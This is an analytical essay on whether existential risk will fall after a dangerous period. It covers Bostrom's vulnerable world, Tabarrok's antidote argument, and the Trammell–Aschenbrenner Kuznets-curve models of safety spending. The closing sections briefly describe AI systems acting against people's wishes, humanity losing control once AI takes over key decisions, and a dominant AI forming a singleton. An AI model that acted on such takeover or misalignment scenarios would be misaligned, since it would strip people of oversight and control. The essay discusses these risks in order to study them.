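Thorstad concludes only that a pessimist who expects risk to fall has to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage new technologies. He does not claim to have shown that risk will rise. He considers explanations based on wisdom, space settlement and economic growth, and finds all three inadequate. In a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one article. This is a large omission, since many of the people who worry most about AI also think it is the most likely way to end that period.

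The required fall is also larger than it may sound. Bostrom has used a scenario in which humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that for humanity to have just a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, risk would have to be about 1.6 in a million per century. Solving (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^(−8) exactly gives a figure closer to 1.8 in a million, but either is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 percent. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, risk would have to fall to about seven in 100 million per century.

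### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom describes a world in which Thorstad's objection would hold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey balls are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but not a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck more than to care.

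Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons, which require plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few groups other than governments can produce either, but nobody knew in advance that the weapons would be so hard to make. He asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Millions of people would then have been able to destroy a city, and a few of them would have wanted to.

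According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, such as arms races. And people's motives vary so widely that at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

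Bostrom discusses four possible responses. Humanity could restrict technological development or change people's motives so that nobody wanted to cause destruction, but he thinks neither would go far enough. He expects more from the other two, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. In his most detailed example, everybody on Earth wears a "freedom tag" that continuously records sound and video, AI scans the recordings, and the police intervene when they find signs of a dangerous project. Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he does not say that doing so would be desirable overall.

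His hypothesis concerns civilisational devastation, which he defines as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Either would be less severe than an existential catastrophe because humanity could recover. A vulnerable world might therefore suffer repeated disasters for a long time without humanity going extinct, so evidence for the hypothesis is not necessarily evidence of high existential risk.

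Still, the urn gives Thorstad's objection a simple mathematical form. Suppose each draw has the same chance p of producing a black ball, whatever came before, and a black ball ends civilisation. The chance of surviving n draws is then (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, as the chance of survival does under a constant risk per century.

### Inventions that protect against other inventions

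In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending political liberty and technological progress, Maxwell Tabarrok objects that the draws are not independent. An invention can be deadly in one world and harmless in another, depending on what else people have invented. He finds support in Bostrom's own paper, which says that the period of vulnerability to easy nuclear weapons would end once people could affordably stop the explosions from causing unacceptable damage. If that protection had come first, the period would never have begun, and easy nuclear weapons would not have been a black ball.

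Bostrom proposes surveillance as a remedy for every black ball, but Tabarrok thinks each danger has several possible remedies. Close supervision of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment, or genetic changes to the human immune system. Bostrom imagines a government confiscating every battery to guard against nuclear weapons that are easy to make, while Tabarrok suggests stronger buildings, or vehicles that would let people live much further apart. Inventions unrelated to a danger can also help if they make people rich enough to pay for safety.

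Even if every dangerous invention has at least one antidote of its own, as Tabarrok assumes, the antidotes may arrive too late. Suppose there are ten dangerous inventions, each with one antidote, and all twenty arrive in random order. Each antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming before its danger. If a danger without an antidote means certain destruction, humanity survives only if every antidote comes before its danger. If the pairs are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

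Humanity's prospects are much better if people can survive for a while without protection from a danger. If each late antidote leaves a gap with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, each pair carries a 5 percent risk overall, and humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. Once it has all the antidotes, these dangers add nothing further to cumulative risk, so technology would have both created a time of perils and ended it. Tabarrok draws conclusions from this about the speed of progress, but its relevance to Thorstad's objection is that the risk from technology can fall even while technology advances.

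His argument that the antidotes exist is weaker. He puts a reasonable upper limit on the ratio of black balls to white ones at about 1 in 500 million and concludes that there are almost certainly enough antidotes. But a large number of harmless inventions does not guarantee that any of them protects against a particular weapon. Past inventions are also weak evidence about future ones, which may draw on new sciences. If draws were independent, even a ratio that low would leave only a 37 percent chance of surviving the next 500 million draws.

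Tabarrok also assumes that a civilisation with all the important technologies would be safe, so that only certain orders of invention are dangerous. It follows that every dangerous invention must have a later one that makes it safe. But that assumption is much of what Thorstad and his opponents disagree about, and a reader who doubts it has no reason to accept the conclusion. Tabarrok has shown that more technology need not raise the risk further just because technology raised it before, but he has not shown that the risk will fall.

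Tabarrok only partly rejects the urn's other simplification, that nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and advises people not to work on bioweapons or on cheaper ways to separate uranium isotopes. Tabarrok agrees that researchers can often foresee an invention's immediate uses, but later uses are much harder to predict. If a nuclear war killed billions of people, quantum mechanics would have been a black ball, but no physicist in the 1920s could have known that.

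Tabarrok's last criticism is that Bostrom's solution, a world government with total surveillance, could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's 15 percent threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. Tabarrok expects that at least 15 percent of people would strongly resent the world government. If it killed its opponents to stay in power, it could reach the threshold by itself. Some of his examples resulted from wars between states, which he accepts a single government would in theory prevent. But that government could still kill its opponents, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition could therefore replace one existential risk with another.

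### Does the danger recur every century?

Another reply to Thorstad is that some of the largest dangers should not be described as a constant risk per century. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall points out that superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, so treating it as a state risk like nuclear war exaggerates the long-run chance of extinction.

On Ord's estimates, this reply alone would leave risk far above the post-peril level in Thorstad's table. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at about 10 percent, out of a total of one in six. If the AI risk is entirely a transition risk and disappears afterwards, while everything else stays the same, the remaining risk is 7.4 percent a century, because 0.9 × 0.926 = 0.833, the overall chance of survival. Humanity would then last about twelve further centuries on average instead of five. Engineered pandemics and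 unforeseen dangers make up most of the remaining risk, and these would also have to recede.

The AI risk may not be a single event either. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that aligning AI could be a long and messy process with no clear end. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post that discusses their argument, compares the task to curing all disease rather than just polio, and adds that alignment might not stay solved. In that case AI would also contribute a state risk.

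Another of Rendall's reasons for rejecting a constant rate is that nobody knows the rate. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower, and a rate of 0.01 percent would raise the chance to 37 percent. Somebody who found the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives 18 percent. If humanity did last 10,000 years, that person would become almost certain that the lower rate was correct. Their estimate of the annual risk would fall from 0.055 percent to 0.01 percent, even though the true rate had never changed.

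A commenter took this idea further in the discussion under *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. The commenter first argued that believers in a time of perils must be overconfident, because they have to assign a tiny probability to extinction in any particular distant century, but later withdrew this argument. For the expected value of the future to be enormous, the risk in the Nth century only has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Believing that it will shrink this fast is not overconfident, because surviving N centuries is evidence that the risk per century is no higher than about 1/N.

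When risk decays this slowly, an eventual catastrophe is certain, but the expected time until it happens can still be infinite. If the hazard rate starts at 0.223 per century and falls as 1/N, where N is the century number, humanity can expect to complete about 52,000 of the next million centuries, compared with four centuries in total at a constant risk of 20 percent per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition that cumulative risk must be finite is therefore stricter than necessary to expect an enormously valuable future.

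But Thorstad's technology objection also applies to this reply. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, so the 1/N rule would put the risk this century at around one in 2,000. Pessimists think the risk is hundreds of times higher, because they believe new technology has made the old record irrelevant. If technology keeps changing as much in the future, it will make later records of survival a poor guide to risk too.

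### How much probability is enough?

Chappell's own reply does not require the time-of-perils view to be likely. He argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless an equally large possibility on the other side cancels it out. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false", and the later article calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell answers that both verdicts could be correct without making safety work any less important.

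Thorstad's own model supports this. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to one in a million per century, the level Shulman expects, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 16,000v. Somebody who gives this version a probability of 1 percent and the simple model 99 percent should value the cut at about 160v, with almost all of that value coming from the version they think is probably false.

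Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that his opponents have not justified the 1 percent probability. A time of perils that gives the future enormous value requires four claims: risk is now very high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century; it will drop within a few centuries; it will drop by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000; and it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. He doubts that the combination deserves a probability of even one in 100,000.

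He also argues that anybody can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes. In his example, the "time of carols", everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10^(−100), and he thinks strong claims about the distant future should have very low probabilities until somebody produces evidence for them. In an earlier forum discussion, Thorstad applied this to the time of perils, arguing that few quantities in nature hold steady, rise quickly, then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect risk to follow this pattern, he would put the chance below one in a million, or perhaps below one in a billion.

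Chappell answered in the comments that dystopias like the time of carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He also complained that Thorstad had changed his argument, since the article had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive but had not claimed that its probability was negligible. Chappell is right about the logic of expected value, and right that a hypothesis can have a probability of 1 percent or much more when the case for it is inconclusive. They still disagree about how probable the hypothesis is.

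Thorstad's starting figure seems too low, because the alternatives to a fall in risk are peculiar too. Risk cannot have been 20 percent a century throughout human history, or humanity would not have survived 2,000 centuries. So anyone who thinks it is 20 percent now already believes it rose sharply not long ago. It might then keep rising, stay level, fluctuate or fall, and a fall does not look a billion times less likely than the others. The time of carols is also a poor comparison, since nobody has proposed a way it could come about, while Shulman listed seven developments that could lower existential risk. Thorstad has a stronger case for the last two of his four claims. Most of the ways risk might fall would not reduce it ten-thousandfold, and fewer still would keep it that low for a million years.

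Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined a version of the view in which aligned AI ends the danger. It split this version into 18 premises and concluded that a probability below 1 percent seemed reasonable, although it noted that 10 percent could be enough to justify making existential risk a priority. It did not estimate the individual premises and allowed that some might be unnecessary. Splitting a view into many parts can make it look less likely than it is, especially when the parts tend to be true together. For example, an AI able to remove one existential risk would probably help with others.

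The probability needed depends on what the safe future would be like. If post-peril risk is one in a million and every century is equally valuable, a probability of about six in a million is enough to double the value that a 10 percent cut has in the simple model. Making the cut worth 100 centuries would take a probability of about 0.6 percent. Rendall's 5 or 10 percent is well above both thresholds, while one in a billion is below both, though it might still matter if later centuries were vastly more valuable than this one.

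Thorstad adds that repeated appeals to small probabilities shrink the expected value of safety work. If the case for that work needs three independent claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, their joint probability is one in a million, and the cut worth 16,000v is worth only 0.016v. He prefers direct arguments that risk will fall. The models in this dispute cannot provide one, because their users choose how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk follows it. A direct argument would have to derive the fall from something else, such as how much people choose to spend on safety as they become richer.

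## The view that economic growth eventually pays for safety

One economic argument for why existential risk would eventually fall is based on ordinary human preferences. The more people consume, the less they gain from consuming more, and the more they lose if they die. A rich enough society should therefore give up a great deal of consumption for safety, even if it cares little about the distant future. Existential risk would rise while people were too poor to pay for safety and fall once they could afford it. Economists call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve.

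They took the name from the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that hardly anyone expects this to happen fast enough to prevent serious environmental harm, although it may prevent the extreme warming that could threaten human survival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in a 2019 draft, which became a working paper in 2020. He and Philip Trammell later replaced his model with a simpler one, which they published in 2024. In *Securing posterity*, an article for Works in Progress magazine, Aschenbrenner summarised the history behind both models. As people grew out of poverty over the past few centuries, they overwhelmingly pursued consumption, so risk rose. Now that they are richer, they are slowly starting to invest more in safety.

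### Why wealth makes life more valuable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure how good a year of life is with a standard utility function:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

C is consumption, scaled so that life at C = 1 is no better than death. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Their main example uses γ = 1.5, which simplifies the formula to 2(1 − 1/√C). The table shows how people's priorities change as they get richer in this example.

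| Consumption | Utility of a year | Gain from 1% more consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.0033 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 0.0025 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.0010 | 18 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set present consumption at about 9, because estimates of what people will pay to avoid death suggest that a year of life is worth roughly four years of consumption. A 1 percent rise in consumption would benefit someone at 100 less than a third as much as someone at 9, and the person at 100 would lose more by dying.

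The pattern depends on γ. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling (2 in this example), and the value of life in the last column grows without limit. If γ is 0.5, utility has no ceiling, and a year of life is never worth more than two years of consumption, however rich people become, so people have no reason to spend an ever larger share of their income on staying alive.

### The first model

In Aschenbrenner's draft, workers and scientists divide their time between a consumption sector and a safety sector. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) groups this model with an earlier one by Charles Jones because inventors in both can choose between conventional technology and safety technology. Jones considered goods that save individual lives, such as medicine, whereas Aschenbrenner considered dangers to everyone at once. He made risk depend on total consumption because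 the climate, for example, responds to total emissions, not emissions per person.

The hazard rate in the draft is proportional to C^ε/H^b, where C is total consumption and H is total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls or more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. (The draft writes β for b, but β means something else in the later model.) If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, C and H grow at the same rate, and the hazard rate grows at ε − b times that rate. If ε is 1.2, b is 1, and the economy grows 3 percent a year, the hazard rate grows 0.6 percent a year.

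If b is larger than ε, risk falls without any change in priorities. If ε is moderately larger than b, keeping a fixed share of workers and scientists in safety makes catastrophe certain. But people value their lives more as they get richer, so they will move more workers and scientists into safety, and risk will rise and then fall. If ε is much larger and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, no allocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe. So even the first model predicts a Kuznets curve only in the middle case. Aschenbrenner calls the difference between ε and b a measure of how fragile the world is.

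### The later model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reduce the choice between consumption and safety to a single number, x, which lies between 0 and 1. A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. Actual consumption is:

C = Ax

The remaining fraction, 1 − x, is what society gives up for safety. It might do so by banning risky production methods, or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is:

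δ = δ̄A^α x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. If x stays the same, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the hazard rate by α percent. If technology stays the same, a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

A planner chooses x at every date to maximise total expected utility, discounting future utility at rate ρ. Cutting x by 1 percent reduces consumption by 1 percent, which lowers utility by 0.01 × C^(1−γ). It also reduces the hazard rate by β percent, which raises expected utility by 0.01 × βδv, where v is the discounted value of humanity's future. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety as long as C^(1−γ) is larger than βδv.

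At first it is larger, because people are poor and technology is not yet very dangerous. The planner keeps x at 1, consumption grows as fast as technology, and the hazard rate grows α times as fast. But with γ above 1, growth makes C^(1−γ) smaller, while the hazard rate and the value of the future both rise. Eventually the two sides are equal. From then on, the planner lowers x just fast enough to keep them equal, which means that:

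δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

This equation shows why humanity's survival depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as consumption grows. The value of the future stops growing because utility has a ceiling, so the hazard rate eventually falls by a constant percentage each year. Cumulative risk is then finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever, leaving aside natural disasters. If γ is below 1, the numerator grows, but v grows equally fast, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level. With γ = 0.5 and the other values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, that level is 0.5 percent a year, so humanity would survive for about 200 years on average. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

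The argument holds even if people are impatient. A higher discount rate lowers v, which delays the fall in risk but does not change whether long-term survival is possible. This is the model's main advantage over the appeal to wisdom, which works only if people start caring much more about the distant future.

The hazard rate here is a state risk, since it depends on what technology exists. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the first model, one commenter imagined growth stopping for a thousand years. In the model, the hazard rate would stay at its current level, but the commenter expected it to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this transition risk in a second version, where the hazard rate also rises with the speed of invention raised to a power ζ. If technology grows at a constant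 rate, the planner faces the same problem as before, with α + ζ in place of α. The Kuznets curve still holds as long as β exceeds α + ζ.

### How long the danger lasts

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and technological growth of 2 percent a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate rises from about 0.02 percent a year in 1949 to about 0.1 percent today, peaks at nearly 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and then falls. In this simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent.

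Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ, growth and the discount rate from the economics literature, but they choose the other values so that the hazard rate matches a well-known estimate today and starts falling about 25 years from now. Because they assume the date of the peak, the 65 percent is not a forecast. The simulation shows how the risk falls after that date.

In the long run, the hazard rate falls slowly, at (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) times the growth rate of technology. With these values, that is 0.5/2.5 × 2 percent, or 0.4 percent a year, so the hazard rate takes about 173 years to halve. Falling by a factor of 100, from 0.1 percent a year to 0.1 percent a century, would take 1,150 years at that pace. Allowing for the rise to the peak and a slightly faster decline just after it, the hazard rate would reach 0.1 percent a century about 1,250 years from now. Reaching 0.01 percent a century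 would take over 1,800 years, and reaching Shulman's one in a million would take nearly 3,000.

The table gives the approximate risk in individual centuries, calculated from the same equations.

| Century from now | Chance of catastrophe, if humanity reaches that century |
|---|---|
| 1st | 14% |
| 2nd | 9% |
| 3rd | 6% |
| 4th | 4% |
| 6th | 1.7% |
| 10th | 0.3% |
| 13th | 0.1% |

Thorstad requires the dangerous period to be short, and he assumes that risk stays at 20 percent a century until the period ends. Here risk takes more than a thousand years to fade, but the hazard rate from today onwards adds up to only about 0.43. That gives humanity a 65 percent chance of survival, almost exactly what it would have after two centuries at 20 percent each.

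Safety work can therefore be enormously valuable even if risk declines slowly. Suppose that natural disasters eventually limit humanity to 8,700 further centuries on average, in line with the estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk would raise the chance of long-term survival by about one percentage point, which is worth more than 80 centuries. That falls between Thorstad's two figures for a dangerous period of two centuries, which are 16 centuries if the later risk is 0.1 percent a century and 160 if it is 0.01 percent. The value of safety work depends more on cumulative risk than on how many years risk takes to fall.

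A larger γ would speed up the decline. With γ = 1.1, a hundredfold drop in the hazard rate would take nearly 5,000 years. With γ = 2, the rate would fall by 0.67 percent a year, and the same drop would take about 690 years. With γ = 3, it would take about 460 years. However large γ is, the decline can never exceed 2 percent a year with these values of α and β, so a hundredfold drop would take at least 230 years.

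All these figures assume that technology keeps growing by 2 percent a year for as long as the decline lasts. After 1,250 years, people would be able to produce about 80 billion times as much as today. They would devote all but one part in three million of it to safety and still consume about 28,000 times as much as people do now. It is hard to believe that growth could continue that long. Elsewhere in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad observes that income per person growing at 2.1 percent a year would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and says that no economist expects exponential growth to last indefinitely.

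If growth stopped after 500 years, the hazard rate would stop falling too, and the remaining risk of about 2 percent a century would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Slower growth might not be enough either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, humanity can survive only if k is large enough. With the values in their simulation, k has to be above 5.

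This creates a problem for combining the Kuznets curve with the argument from technological maturity. At maturity, people have nearly run out of important things to invent, but risk falls along the curve only if they keep getting richer. Growth could continue for a while after the last important discovery, for instance through space settlement, but it would have to make up for everything the model attributes to better technology.

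### Is consumption or technology the driver?

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's first model one of the best arguments for the time of perils. His main objection is that it wrongly treats consumption as the source of risk. That makes sense for climate change, since people emit carbon when they produce and consume goods. But those who think existential risk is high mostly fear misaligned AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as machine learning and biotechnology improve, whether or not people consume more. If so, slowing down technology may be the way to reduce risk, and a society that only consumed less would still be in danger.

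One could try to repair the first model by replacing consumption with technology in the hazard rate formula, but Thorstad doubts that the results would carry over. Technology is an input to production and consumption is an output, and there is no general reason for a result about outputs to hold for inputs. Technology is also used in both sectors, so the same progress can both reduce and increase risk.

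Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model is robust to this criticism. Its hazard rate contains A directly, and they set α above zero to concede that better technology has raised risk in the past and would keep raising it if policy stayed the same. They therefore accept the weaker form of the future reading of the driver claim, and risk still falls in their model.

This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but part of the problem remains. Because C = Ax, the hazard rate can also be written as:

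δ = δ̄A^(α−β) C^β

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so the exponent on A is negative. If people keep their consumption constant and spend all the gains from new technology on safety, progress lowers their risk. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology at constant consumption halves the hazard rate. So technology drives risk in this model only because people use some of the gains to consume more. Whether they could prevent this increase in risk by keeping consumption constant depends on whether β really is larger than α.

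Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption that β is larger than α by considering the alternative. If β were no larger than α, people could not lower the hazard rate without cutting consumption, and they could escape catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would destroy civilisation in another way. Changing the speed of growth could not then affect long-term survival, which is a good reason to set the case aside when deciding whether to speed up or slow down growth. But it isn't evidence that β is larger than α, and someone who doubts that the time of perils will end may doubt that very assumption.

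Thorstad's second objection gives some reason for doubt. He argues that moving people into the safety sector often achieves little with existing technology, and that new safety technology can create its own risks, as an asteroid deflection system might. A similar worry about the later model is that no feasible amount of safety spending can offset some of the dangers new technology creates. One example would be Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons, which a single person could make with a battery and some metal. The model assumes that the planner sets one x for the whole world and everybody complies. If one such person can ignore the policy, halving x everywhere else may barely change the hazard rate.

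For other dangers the assumption is reasonable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a government that doubles its spending on monitoring wastewater for new pathogens can protect people from every laboratory at once. They also no longer rely on wealth alone. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, they say technological development can lower risk indirectly in two ways, by making people richer and more willing to pay for safety, and by bringing forward technological solutions. The second works even if consumption has nothing to do with the danger, but relying on it requires a reason to expect that the solutions exist, and the argument from wealth cannot provide one.

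### Would anyone choose the optimal policy?

The planner in the model weighs the whole world's losses from a catastrophe against the whole world's costs of preventing it, but no government is in that position. Thorstad points out that safety from existential risk is a global public good. Every country benefits from it regardless of who paid, so each would rather leave the expense to others, and economic theory predicts that countries will provide far too little of it. He adds that short election cycles and cognitive biases make governments neglect the future for reasons that a discount rate doesn't capture.

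Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not model this situation, but their equations give a rough idea of how much it could matter. Suppose the world has twenty equal countries. Each chooses its own x for the benefit of its own citizens, and the hazard rate depends on the average x. If one country cuts consumption by 1 percent, its citizens lose the full 1 percent, but the global hazard rate falls by only a twentieth as much as if every country had done the same. Each country therefore waits until the danger is much greater before giving up consumption for safety. With the simulation's values, countries start doing so about 135 years from now instead of 25. The hazard rate peaks at about 1.6 percent a year instead of just under 0.2, and humanity's chance of surviving falls from 65 percent to about 2 percent.

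The hazard rate in the divided world still follows a Kuznets curve, falling by 0.4 percent a year in the long run. Wealth can therefore produce the shape of the curve without much help from good policy, but most of the chance of survival comes from cooperation. In a world that is getting richer, the twentyfold increase in concern for safety that comes with unity, which Thorstad dismissed as too small, can make the difference between probable extinction and probable survival.

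Real countries can negotiate, unlike the twenty in this example, so 2 percent may be too pessimistic. Competition could also make things worse. Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) studies teams that compete to build powerful AI. If racing makes them richer, they stop racing once they are rich enough, as the Kuznets curve suggests. But they often invest less in safety than a planner would. Trust between the teams helps, and so does a large lead, since a team far enough ahead can take every worthwhile precaution and still win.

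Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a ten-thousandth of one percent of global output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it leaves out consumption that regulation prevents and precautions that people take mainly against smaller disasters. They also note that spending has risen. Three hundred years ago, hardly anyone had conceived of humans causing a catastrophe that would end humanity, so nobody was paying to prevent one.

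Low spending today is consistent with their simulation, in which optimal spending is zero for another 25 years. They admit that this is unappealing. It arises because giving up the first 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard rate by only about 2 percent. If the first safety measures were much more effective, as one would expect when cheap precautions are still available, the planner would begin spending before the hazard rate peaked, and the long-run path would be the same. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue that governments do far less than they should, even if they discount the future at a conventional rate.

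Jones addresses the amount of spending directly in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The answer depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove, and the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation illustrate the effect of each. With those values, humanity's discounted future is worth about 210 years of current consumption at today's level of wealth. The planner would therefore give up about a fifth of one year's consumption to eliminate that year's 0.1 percent hazard. But a 1 percent cut in consumption removes only a fiftieth of the hazard, which is worth about 0.45 percent of consumption, so the cut isn't worth making. If AI raised the hazard rate to 1 percent a year, the same cut would be worth about four times what it cost. Someone who expects a high risk from AI soon should thus want large spending now, even with an ordinary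 discount rate and no special concern for distant generations.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They compare one future, in which such AI is aligned and the economy grows very fast, with several in which it is misaligned and humanity goes extinct, either at once or after a period of growth. When extinction comes later, risk can build up unnoticed while consumption grows, and it keeps rising if nobody acts to reduce it. They find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI if the risk could not be eliminated. They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety.

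They find an exception if utility has no ceiling, because the benefits of explosive growth can then outweigh the loss of humanity's future. Even so, the planner would still pay remarkably large amounts to reduce the risk. The Kuznets curve also disappears under this assumption, which holds if γ is 1 or lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support a γ above 1, but those studies concern how people respond to ordinary changes in income. Applying their estimates to people thousands of times richer is a large extrapolation.

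Spending on safety also has to work quickly enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. He models the period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost all cognitive work, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a regulator limits the monthly hazard and allows at most 12 months of delay. By the end of the period, the hazard without safety research would be 57 times the limit, so the research would have to halve it nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, this takes at least 17 months with *all* of a laboratory's computing power. If it were less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy could meet both limits.

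In the simulation of the Kuznets curve, by contrast, the planner has 25 years before any spending is worthwhile and then more than a thousand years to increase it. If the greatest danger comes from a transition that lasts a few years, the transition will be over when growing wealth has barely begun to change people's priorities. Faster growth might help, because the AI that creates the danger could also make people rich much sooner. But Growiec and Prettner expect that if AI takes over the world's main decisions, people will not be able to take them back, and that alignment therefore has to succeed on the first critical attempt. A society that became willing to pay for safety only after such a takeover could no longer choose x.

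## The view that advanced AI could end the dangerous period or prolong it

Economic growth reduces risk slowly, and people could lose control of advanced AI before greater wealth has changed their priorities. But AI might also protect humanity in ways that wealth alone cannot, by studying dangers, watching for them and enforcing agreements.

AI could change the course of existential risk in three ways. It adds a danger of its own, since people may lose control of it or use it against each other. It could speed up research in every other field, so that both dangerous and protective inventions arrive sooner. And it could provide protection and coordination strong enough to keep risk low for a very long time.

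Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how strong that protection would have to be. He puts the risk from AI this century at about 10 percent, which leaves about 7.4 percent for everything else. Suppose that humanity survives the arrival of AI and that all the other risk comes from new discoveries. If AI makes those discoveries arrive ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the other risk rises to 54 percent a century. Reducing it to 0.01 percent, the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table, would require cutting the hazard rate by a factor of about 7,700, or 770 without the speed-up.

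Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a speed-up of about this size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. They think this could happen even if AI systems did not improve themselves, computing power for AI stopped growing, and algorithms improved more slowly than they do now.

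Political institutions might not speed up as much as technology. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, but governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol until thirteen years later. If technology moved ten times as fast and diplomacy did not, the world would go through 130 years' worth of invention during a delay of that length. AI could help diplomats draft and check a treaty, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it.

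Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also describes the present as a dangerous period that humanity can survive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he worries about AI systems that act against people's wishes, individuals who use AI to cause mass destruction, and governments or companies that use it to seize power. Building an AI that obeys its owners would address only the first of these dangers.

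### A single order that keeps risk low

The best-known optimistic scenario involves a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI could each fit this definition.

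Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one is attractive because it would solve coordination problems that might be unsolvable in a world of many independent powers. In an arms race, for example, two countries may both prefer to disarm, but neither can be sure that the other will. An agency above both could check that they had disarmed and punish cheating. In the earlier example of twenty equal countries, cooperation raised humanity's chance of survival from about 2 percent to 65 percent.

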